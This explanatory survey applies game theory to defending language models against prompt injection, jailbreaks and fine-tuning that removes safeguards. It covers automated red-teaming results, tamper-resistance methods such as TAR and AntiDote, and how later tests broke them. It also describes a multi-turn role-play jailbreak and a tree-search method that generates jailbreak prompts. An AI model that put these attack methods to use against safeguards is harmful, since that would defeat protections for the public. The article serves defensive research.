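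In a test closer to what happens after release, GPT-Red queried GPT-5.6 and wrote new attacks. These were indirect injections in scenarios that GPT-5.6 had not trained on, and fewer than 4% succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the latter two being smaller models. Direct injections succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

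OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that these rates are averages over attempts. They don't give the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are easier than others and the attacker learns from its failures. The rates also can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios instead of attempts.

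The queries make this a stronger test than replaying old prompts, because GPT-Red could adapt its wording to GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red's weights stayed the same, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from that same model. An attacker retrained against GPT-5.6 could develop new strategies over thousands of tasks and carry them from one task to the next. Training gave GPT-Red a large advantage over GPT-5.5 even when both could query the target, so a retrained attacker would probably exceed 4%, though the test doesn't show by how much.

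These results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks. GPT-Red's training included jailbreaks, with a reward for getting close to a maximally harmful answer, but excluded requests to translate or otherwise superficially change harmful material already in the prompt. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several turns. In OpenAI's tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, with no clear counterpart to the large gain against prompt injections.

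GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Since Astra's training extended the GPT-Red approach, this again tests it against a familiar kind of attacker. The jailbreak tests are more informative about new attackers. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the multi-turn tests used attackers quite different from those in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both the fixed and multi-turn tests.

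### What does keeping old attacks change?

The simplest remedy for cycling is to keep every successful attack and train each new defender on the whole collection. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) does this for models that accept images as well as text. After each round of attacks, it adds the successful ones to an archive, pairs each with a safe reply, and trains the defender on the archive. The training data also includes harmless requests to keep the defender from refusing too often.

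The two-family game shows how an archive dampens the cycle. Suppose the defender trains on equal-sized batches of attacks from every round so far, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model that blocks each family half the time. If role-play makes up a share $\alpha$ of the archive, the defender blocks role-play with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2\alpha - 1)/\beta}}$$

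The attacker responds to the newest defender in each round and uses role-play when both families work equally well. After an even number of rounds, the archive is balanced and a fresh attacker succeeds half the time. After an odd number, it has one extra batch of role-play. The table shows how often a fresh attacker then succeeds when $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Rounds | Training on the latest attack | Training on the archive |
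|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% |
| 11 | 100% | 71% |
| 51 | 100% | 55% |

A small archive still gives the latest attack too much influence. A developer could correct this by giving each family equal weight, but would need to know which prompts belong to the same family. An archive also can't protect against a third family that no attacker has used yet.

Developers can keep old attackers as well as old prompts. An old attacker can write new prompts and adapt them to the current defender, so it is harder to defeat by memorising examples. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoER* with indirect prompt injections against Qwen3.5-9B. In their tasks, the attacker could inject text several times and see how the defender reacted. During training, they mixed current opponents with earlier versions of both the attacker and the defender.

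Mixing in old opponents helped only slightly. The defender completed 51.7% of tasks safely without old opponents, 54.1% with old opponents for both sides, and about 52% or 53% with old opponents for only one side. These figures come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against the defender trained with old opponents.

Using the saved attackers to generate training examples produced a much larger improvement. Zhang and colleagues had these attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept 5,760 examples, mostly of the stronger models finishing the task without obeying the attacker. They then trained the defender to imitate these examples. To separate the effect of joint training from that of the saved attackers, they also tried a defender without joint training, and examples in which the stronger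 models faced fixed attacks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attack succeeded.

| Defender before imitation | Attacks in the examples | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint training | Fixed | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| No joint training | From saved attackers | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Joint training | Fixed | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Joint training | From saved attackers | 0.3 | 5.0 |

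Joint training and the saved attackers each helped, and combining them worked best. However, the defender also learned from stronger models, which may not exist when a company is training its own best model. The best defender's failure rate rose from 0.3% to 5% under eight attempts, two from each of four saved attackers, so testing against one attacker can miss weaknesses that several would find.

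A population of attackers helps most if its members differ. All the attackers in CoER started from the same base model as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers built on other models might expose weaknesses that these missed.

### Attacking the finished defender

Another remedy is to train the attacker for longer before the defender's last update. This helps if the attacker has lagged behind, because the defender then learns from attacks better suited to its current version. Longer training changes nothing in the two-family game, where the attacker already plays its best response in every round and the defender's final update then makes that response obsolete. In a real model, a small final update would help because it is less likely to open a new weakness.

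The developer has to freeze the finished defender and train an attacker against it to find out whether a weakness remains. Zhang and colleagues did this with their final model, resuming reinforcement learning from a saved attacker. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.59% of the cases in which it had a chance to inject text. This is the most direct evidence here that a jointly trained defender can withstand an attacker that is trained after it.

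An attacker that succeeds in only about one case in 200 rarely receives a reward, so reinforcement learning has little to work with. This weakens the result, since good attacks may have existed that the attacker never came across and so couldn't learn from. Starting several attackers from different models, or first teaching them attacks that human testers found, would make a failure more convincing evidence that no good attacks existed.

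Fresh attackers can also help developers choose which version to release. Zhang and colleagues chose the version of their defender for the imitation stage by its reward during joint training, which depends on the opponents it faced. In the two-family game, a developer using this rule could choose a defender that blocks only the latest attack, because it stops every attack from the training attacker while the even-handed defender stops only half. If the developer instead trained a new attacker against each candidate, the defender that blocks only the latest attack would fail every time and the even-handed one half the time. The developer could then choose the candidate that does best after the attacker responds, as a Stackelberg leader does, but only from the candidates that training has produced.

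Replaying old jailbreaks, as OpenAI did on Astra, can show that a defender no longer blocks attacks it used to block. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which can reveal weaknesses that the last update introduced. If the developer repairs those weaknesses, the repaired model is again newer than its attackers and needs another test.

Developers can continue this testing after they release a hosted model. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and said it would continue automated red-teaming throughout deployment. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again.

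## What happens when the attacker can retrain the model?

Released weights are the clearest case of a Stackelberg commitment, because the developer can no longer change them in response to an attack. The attacker, who is the follower in this game, is unusually powerful because they can alter the defending model itself by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples they choose).

A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can defend it more easily than one that releases the weights, because it can screen the training data, change how the training works, and test or repair the result before anyone uses it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that these defences all require control over the fine-tuning, so only safeguards built in before release can protect open weights. But fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove the refusals that ordinary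 safety training produces, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

### The developer's bilevel problem

Let $\theta$ be the released weights and $A(\theta)$ the weights after an attack $A$. Let $H$ measure a model's harmful ability and $C$ its loss on ordinary tasks. The developer wants to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \; H(A(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

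where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the attacks that the attacker can afford. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, state the problem in essentially this form. The constraint is necessary because a developer could otherwise win by releasing random weights.

If the attack is fine-tuning, the inner problem is a training run of $K$ steps that starts from the released weights:

$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla L_A(\theta_k), \qquad A(\theta) = \theta_K$$

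Here $L_A$ is the attacker's loss and $\alpha$ its learning rate. The limit on $K$ is essential because an attacker with unlimited computing power could ignore the released weights and train a new model, so nothing the developer did to $\theta$ would matter. This kind of safeguard can at most increase the computing power an attack requires.

Solving the problem exactly would require searching over complete fine-tuning runs for every small update to the defender, so practical methods use a few simulated attackers instead.

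### Self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to build a model that is no more useful for a harmful task than one with random weights, so that an attacker might as well start from scratch. Its method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for the harmful task. It then changes the original weights to raise that attacker's loss, while training the model to stay good at a permitted task.

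The test of MLAC used a very small language model that read professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender from biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. MLAC simulated an attacker who took 16 fine-tuning steps. The real attackers could take up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings, but they still did little better than attackers starting from random weights. An older method, which removed information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attackers.

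### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), minimises

$$\lambda_{TR}\;\mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{A}_{train}}\big[L_{TR}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{R}\,L_{R}(\theta)$$

The first term measures what the model can do after a simulated attack, and the second measures how much ordinary ability it has lost. Training works as follows:

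1. Install an initial safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this pushes the model's internal representations of dangerous text towards random vectors. For refusals, it is ordinary refusal training.
2. Sample simulated attackers, each of which fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. For biosecurity there were six, with three kinds of training data and two learning rates.
3. At several points along each attack, calculate the outer loss $L_{TR}$ on text that the attacker has not trained on.
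4. Calculate the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights, and apply it to the original weights.
5. Add the gradient of the retained-ability term $L_R$. This term penalises poor predictions on harmless text and changes in the model's internal representations of it.
6. Update the original weights, discard the attacked ones and repeat. Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

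When the outer loss is the negative of the attacker's loss, as in MLAC, the game is zero-sum. With this loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded high entropy, so that the attacked model would spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum entropy is $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$. The model trained this way eventually resisted the simulated attacker at every step.

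The fourth step contains the first-order approximation. A small change to the original weights changes the weights after one attack step by

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{d\theta} = I - \alpha\,\nabla^2 L_A(\theta)$$

and the exact gradient needs the product of 64 such matrices. TAR replaces the whole product with the identity matrix $I$. It therefore takes account of where the attack ends up, but not of how a different starting point would have changed the attacker's steps. This omits part of the leader's full gradient.

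Suppose each attack step removes 5% of the distance between a weight and the value the attacker wants. After 64 steps, less than 4% of any change the defender made to that weight is left. If each step removes only 0.1%, about 94% is left. The approximation treats both changes as if they survived in full, so a defender relying on it can't distinguish a change that the attacker will soon undo from one that will last.

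### TAR's results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects, where guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects, usually with 500 steps per attack. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. LLMU was the best of the four methods in their main comparison.

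| Subject | Unprotected model | LLMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR kept accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions much closer to random guessing than LLMU did, but it greatly reduced the models' general knowledge. Honest users could still fine-tune the protected models. Training the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only 2 points.

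The results for refusals were weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. On this test, TAR also made the model easier to jailbreak for attackers who did not fine-tune it, with prompts succeeding 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model.

Resistance also depended on which attacks the developers simulated during training. A two-stage attack had raised the biosecurity score of an earlier version of the model to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step form of this attack to training, the score following the 500-step form fell to 29.7%. A developer can therefore repair a known weakness, but only before release.

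### The same attacks with small changes

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of TAR's biosecurity tests, each a 1,000-step attack, with the original code and the released model. In the original tests, two attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded, scoring about 45%. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

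Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a bug had caused their tests to reuse data orders from TAR's training. After they fixed the bug, the safeguard still held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data.

Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program or slightly different settings. Fine-tuning on biology text that contained none of the dangerous material restored much of the lost score, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. In the first released version, asking the questions in the model's usual chat format raised the score from chance to above 45% without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues traced that weakness to dangerous text in their supposedly harmless training data, and it was gone from a retrained version. But Qi and colleagues found the new version overly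 sensitive to harmless biology questions.

They found similar problems in RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. Its original tests had used the same data order every time. With random orders, the most successful of five attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also largely undid the safeguard.

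### Why the simulated attacker was a poor substitute

In game terms, TAR's developers solved for a follower weaker than the real one, since theirs took 64 training steps and attackers in the re-evaluation took 1,000. If each step removed 1% of what remained of a protective change, about 53% of the change would be left after 64 steps, but less than 1% after 500. TAR did better than this calculation predicts, often holding for 500 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks made the protection last longer. But an attacker can always train for longer than the simulation did.

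The simulated follower also covered too narrow a range of attacks. Every simulated attacker retrained all of the model's weights, but both teams found that training only a small set of added weights largely broke the safeguard. The simulated attackers also used fixed settings, whereas MLAC's attacker learned its own learning rate. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. A real attacker can change its settings to adapt to this instability, unlike the simulated ones.

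Finally, TAR minimises an average over attackers, while a Stackelberg follower chooses the attack that works best. Suppose 26 of 28 attacks leave the model at the guessing score of 25% and the other two raise it to 65%. The average score of about 28% makes the defence look successful, but an attacker who tries all 28 attacks gets 65%. The first version of TAR's tests had 28 attacks, only two of which were of the kind that broke it. For this reason, Qi and colleagues argue that security tests should emphasise the worst result.

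### Attackers that learn during training

AntiDote (Sanyal et al., 2026) replaces simulated fine-tuning with a learned attacker, a separate neural network that reads the defender's internal activations on a harmful prompt. The attacker then produces a small set of weight changes designed to make the defender prefer a harmful answer. This takes one pass through the network instead of 64 training steps.

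The attacker and defender train in turns. The attacker learns to produce more damaging changes while the defender stays fixed. The defender then learns to prefer the safe answer even with those changes in place. It also trains on ordinary tasks with the attacker's changes removed, so that the attack doesn't interfere with learning those tasks.

This addresses two of TAR's problems, because the attacker adapts as the defender improves, and the defender's gradient can include how a change in its own weights would alter the attack. Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, against 52 attacks that included jailbreak prompts and changes to the weights. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, AntiDote reduced their measure of harmful output by up to 78% and lowered scores on general tests by less than 0.5%.

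However, AntiDote's attacker is still only a substitute for a real one. The defender learns to withstand the changes that one network can produce in a single pass, but a real attacker may reach quite different weights after hundreds of training steps. TAR also looked strong in its developers' own tests, so AntiDote would be tested more informatively if other researchers tuned their attacks against it.

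*TamperBench* applies that kind of test to other safeguards. Hossain and colleagues ran nine types of tampering on 21 open models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of attack and model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but no longer works well is of little use to an attacker.

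For every model, including five with special safeguards, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 relative to the same model without protection. But before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 without it. One type of attack did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, but other types did more to the remaining seven, so testing against a single type could miss a model's main weakness.

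Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven safeguards, not including AntiDote, and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. TAR did slightly better than most, reducing the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, but it had no effect on the other two. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Casper and others observed that papers on such safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best safeguards have lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

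Newer work focuses on this gap. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) strengthens the attacks simulated during training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode when an attacker keeps training. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout an attack instead of only before and after it. These measurements are closer to what a developer needs to know about deterrence, because they show how much harmful ability the attacker gains with each additional step.

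A model that resisted all fine-tuning could still be tampered with. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it. A developer who simulates only fine-tuning may therefore be defending against an attack that the follower does not need.

### Removing the knowledge before training

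A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep some harmless documents that the term list had flagged. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

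The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities.

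Data filtering involves no simulated attacker, so the defence can't overfit to one. TAR is meant to make existing knowledge hard to recover, but an attacker may find a route that the simulation missed. With a filtered model, any attack has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which requires suitable data as well as computing power.

But an attacker can also supply dangerous information in the prompt, for example through a search tool, instead of teaching the model everything through fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use information supplied this way. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

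Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. It can keep a model from learning specialised facts about viruses, but a model needs only ordinary language to write threats or abuse. The developer must also decide before training begins what to remove. If the developer later finds that the filter missed something, it may have to train the model again from the start, whereas it can apply TAR to a finished model.

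Overcoming resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may also cost less than it sounds. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that this much fine-tuning cost about $200, or 2 cents per step. At that rate, the 500 steps in TAR's tests would cost about $10. Larger models cost more per step, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed varies with model size. The price matters because a built-in safeguard deters an attacker only if breaking it costs more than the result is worth.

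One attacker can also pay to retrain the model for many others. Suppose retraining costs $200 and 50 people would each pay $10 for a model without safeguards. None of them would retrain it alone, but someone could profit by retraining it once and selling them copies for a total of $500. If someone publishes the retrained model, other attackers can get it for free.

### Could a simultaneous model fit?

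In a simultaneous-move model, the attacker chooses a fine-tuning recipe without knowing which safeguard the model has. This reasonably describes someone who reuses a standard recipe on every new model. It fits even better when a user fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens its safeguards, since that user isn't responding to the safeguards at all. Qi and colleagues call this accidental weakening the average-case safety problem, in contrast to the worst-case security problem of stopping any attacker.

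Even a fixed fine-tuning recipe changes different models' weights differently, because its gradients depend on the released weights. The defender in the simultaneous-move game must therefore still work out what fine-tuning would do to its own weights, but it can treat the mix of recipes as fixed. TAR's objective has this form, since it averages over attackers whose data and settings don't depend on the safeguard. This makes TAR a better match for users with known habits than for attackers who study the model.

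An experiment in *TamperBench* comes close to testing this. Hossain and colleagues first found the best weak attack on an unprotected model, limited to 64 steps and training data that was 2% harmful. They tuned two safeguards against that fixed attack, then searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the protected models. One safeguard, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. After the strong attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both safeguards. Tuning a safeguard against one fixed attack can therefore help even if the attacker changes the attack's settings, provided the attacker is still limited to few steps and little harmful data.

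Whether such a defence is worth choosing depends on how many attackers try again. Suppose 90% of attackers use recipe A and 10% use recipe B. One safeguard stops A completely and does nothing against B. Another makes both recipes expensive enough that 60% of attackers give up for good. If everyone tries only once, the first safeguard lets through 10% of attackers and the second lets through 40%. But if more than a third of those who fail with A switch to B, the first safeguard lets through more than 40%.

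An attacker with released weights can easily try again, because they can see that the first attempt failed, still have the original weights, and have no account for the developer to close. An attacker who began without studying the safeguard can therefore become a Stackelberg follower after one failed run. The simultaneous model may still be the better guide to accidental damage by ordinary users. But when misuse could cause a catastrophe, a developer should assume a follower who keeps trying, because one attacker who succeeds can share the retrained model with everyone else.

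## Does commitment matter within a single conversation?

Many jailbreaks spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. The attacker reads every reply before writing the next message, so an early reply can affect what the attacker asks later. If the defender has committed to its later replies, that commitment can also influence whether the attacker continues long enough to receive them.

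### A conversation as a game tree

Game theorists call a game in which players move in sequence an extensive-form game, and draw it as a tree. Each point in the tree is a history, the list of everything both sides have written so far. When the defender is about to reply at turn $t$, the history is

$$h_t = (m_1, d_1, m_2, d_2, \dots, m_t)$$

where each $m$ is a message from the sender and each $d$ is the defender's reply. The defender can answer, refuse or steer the conversation elsewhere, and the sender can then write another message or leave. A branch ends when the conversation does, perhaps with harmful output, a helpful answer or a refusal, and the ending determines both sides' payoffs.

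The sender knows more than the defender. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a training method for multi-turn safety, includes all the messages so far in both players' states, but includes the attacker's goal only in the attacker's state. A game with legitimate users also needs a chance move at the start to decide which kind of sender the defender faces.

The defender's policy $\pi_D(d \mid h)$ gives the probability of each reply after every possible history, including conversations that never take place. The reply to a question can therefore depend on how the conversation opened. In the Stackelberg model, the developer fixes this whole policy before the first message arrives.

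Finding the best such policy is hard. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) show in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* that if both players see every move and nothing happens by chance, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. Chance moves or hidden information make the problem NP-hard. Even the easy version is impractical for language, because a conversation with ten moves and only 1,000 possible messages at each has $10^{30}$ possible endings.

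### A two-turn example

Suppose a conversation about farming leads to a follow-up question about how pesticides damage nerves. The question could come from a farm worker or from someone interested in chemical weapons, and the defender can't tell which. If all the attackers take part, 90% of the people who ask it are legitimate.

The defender gets 1 for answering a legitimate user, −6 for answering an attacker, and 0 for refusing. An attacker gains 1 from an answer but loses 0.5 in reaching the second turn, for example through time spent on the opening questions. Legitimate users ask the question whatever the defender does. The table gives the defender's average payoff per potential sender.

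| Reply to the follow-up | Do attackers take part? | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | Yes | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Answer half the time | No | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Always refuse | No | 0 |

A defender that decides when the question arrives will answer everyone, because answering yields 0.3 and refusing yields 0. Attackers expect this and take part, earning 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each. If the defender has committed to answering half the time, an attacker expects 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and stays away, provided that ties go in the defender's favour. Answering 49% of the time removes the tie and still earns the defender 0.441. To deter attackers this way, the defender has to refuse about half of its legitimate users.

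The gain depends on randomising, because both fixed policies earn less. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) contains a similar example, in which the leader earns 2 from the best fixed commitment and 2.8 from a random mix.

The half-and-half commitment is not subgame-perfect. If the attackers stay away, everyone who asks is legitimate, and the defender could double its payoff to 0.9 by answering them all. Its policy is therefore not a best response, so the two strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium, which every subgame-perfect equilibrium must be. Even if all the attackers did turn up, the defender would get 0.3 from answering everyone and only 0.15 from answering half. A defender that is free to choose at the second turn will therefore always answer.

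Commitment is compatible with subgame perfection in a larger game that includes committing as a move. Conitzer points out that a Stackelberg strategy is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium of that larger game. In the jailbreak setting, the developer makes this move by choosing the model's weights before release.

### Why the second turn cannot be judged alone

The best reply to the follow-up depends on how much the attacker gave up to reach the second turn. If reaching it reduces the attacker's payoff by $c$, the defender can keep attackers away by answering with probability $c$, which earns the defender $0.9c$. This is better than answering everyone only if $c$ is more than one third. When $c$ is 0.8, the defender should answer 80% of the time, and when $c$ is 0.2, it should answer everyone. The attacker has already taken this loss when the follow-up arrives, so a defender that considers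 only future payoffs will ignore it.

Ling, Kolter and Fang (2022), in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games*, show that this is a general problem for learning. In their example, the follower can leave, which gives both players 0, or stay and let the leader choose between two outcomes. The first gives the leader 10 and the follower −1, and the second gives them −1 and 1 respectively. Without commitment, the leader would choose the first outcome, so the follower leaves. If the leader commits to choosing by a fair coin toss, the follower expects 0 from staying and, with ties broken in the leader's favour, stays. The leader then earns 4.5 on average. Randomising helps this leader by attracting the follower, whereas in the pesticide example it keeps attackers away.

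Many reinforcement learning systems summarise each state by one number, the expected future payoff. Ling and colleagues prove that no single number is enough for a committed leader. If the follower gets $k$ from leaving, with $k$ between −1 and 1, and leaving is bad enough for the leader, the leader's best payoff is $(9 - 11k)/2$. Because this payoff depends on $k$, the summary of the later state must contain the whole line. Ling and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict, for each state, a curve giving the leader's best payoff for every payoff it might promise the follower.

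### How training can remove the commitment

Suppose a developer keeps training the half-and-half defender and scores each reply to the follow-up on its own. While the attackers stay away, answers score 1 and refusals score 0, so training makes answers more likely. Once the defender answers more than half the time, the attackers return, but answers still score 0.3 on average. Training therefore continues until the defender answers everyone, and by then its payoff has fallen from 0.45 to 0.3.

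Scoring the whole conversation doesn't prevent this by itself. If the defender answers with probability $p$, its payoff per potential sender is

$$U_D(p) = \begin{cases} 0.9p & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ 0.3p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The payoff drops from 0.45 to 0.15 just above one half, but it rises with $p$ everywhere else. An update that treats the set of conversations as fixed reflects only the rises. To learn to deter attackers, the defender has to train against attackers who can opt out, and its objective must account for that choice. If attackers' costs varied, the drop would become a downward slope, which the leader's gradient could capture.

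A committed defender can also respond poorly in conversations that a best-responding attacker would never start. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) addresses this by requiring a commitment to remain optimal off the expected path and to withstand small mistakes by the follower, who is the attacker here.

### The Purple Agent

Han and Zhu implement a game tree in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*. Their defence is called the Purple Agent because it combines the work of an attacking red team and a defending blue team.

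In Han and Zhu's game tree, every conversation ends as a jailbreak, a safe interaction or a blocked request. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, while the other endings give both players 0. In each round, the defender chooses the reply with the best outcome for itself, assuming the attacker will read it and write the most damaging follow-up. Working backwards from the last round gives what they call a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium.

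In their example, an attacker asks the model to play a character named ExplodoBot3000. A refusal ends the attempt. Offering a safety tip instead avoids immediate harm but lets the attacker continue and ask how the character would explain smoke. Answering that question completes the jailbreak, so a reply that looks safe at one turn can turn out to be a mistake two messages later.

Commitment cannot help the defender in this game. A defender that blocks every request earns 0, the most it can get, and it has no reason to do anything else when a request arrives. The payoffs don't include helpfulness, so this game lacks the trade-off that made commitment valuable in the pesticide example.

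Since the full tree is far too large to explore, Han and Zhu sample it with rapidly exploring random trees, a method that robots use to plan a path around obstacles. The search for jailbreaks repeats four steps:

1. Generate a random candidate prompt, for example one that uses role-play.
2. Find the prompt already in the tree that is closest to it in meaning.
3. Write a new prompt that lies between the two.
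4. Send the new prompt to the model. A safe or redirecting reply lets the branch grow, while a refusal or a jailbreak ends it.

The Purple Agent runs this search itself and keeps two lists of dangerous prompts. One holds prompts that have already jailbroken the model. For the other, the agent simulates follow-ups an attacker might write after a safe reply and stores those that would succeed. It blocks any new prompt within a distance of 0.35 of a stored one, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least about 0.94 (the maximum is 1).

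### A local condition and a real equilibrium

Han and Zhu judge the defence by a condition they call a local ε-equilibrium:

$$\bar v(h_t) \le v(h_t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the current prompt produces a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and $\bar v$ is the average success of prompts sampled nearby. The aim is for $v$ to be 0 and for the condition to hold with a small ε. If the current prompt fails but many of its neighbours succeed, Han and Zhu call the defender's safety "fragile".

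This condition is much weaker than an equilibrium, which would limit the attacker's gain from its best alternative. If one in 100 nearby prompts works, the average success is 0.01 and the condition holds with an ε of 0.01, but an attacker who finds the working prompt gains 1. The condition also doesn't restrict distant prompts, so it could hold around one role-play while a very different one succeeded every time.

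The experiments ran the search against four models, with and without the Purple Agent. The guided search tries several continuations and keeps those that produce the most jailbreaks. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks in 100 queries over five runs.

| Model | Ordinary search | With Purple Agent | Guided search | With Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
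| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence reduced the average in every case, though the results varied between runs. For Llama under ordinary search, the undefended average had a standard deviation of 15.1, so the drop of 7.8 could be due to chance. The defence was less effective against longer attacks. With guided search on DeepSeek-V3, the Purple Agent reduced jailbreaks by 71% at 50 queries, 62% at 100 and 50% at 200. At 200 queries, an average of 39.4 attempts still succeeded.

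Han and Zhu also plotted the successful prompts by meaning. These prompts formed dense clusters without the defence but were sparse and isolated with it. Han and Zhu interpret this as evidence of a local equilibrium. However, the agent blocks anything close to a known jailbreak, so the prompts that still succeed would be spread out even if many vulnerable areas remained.

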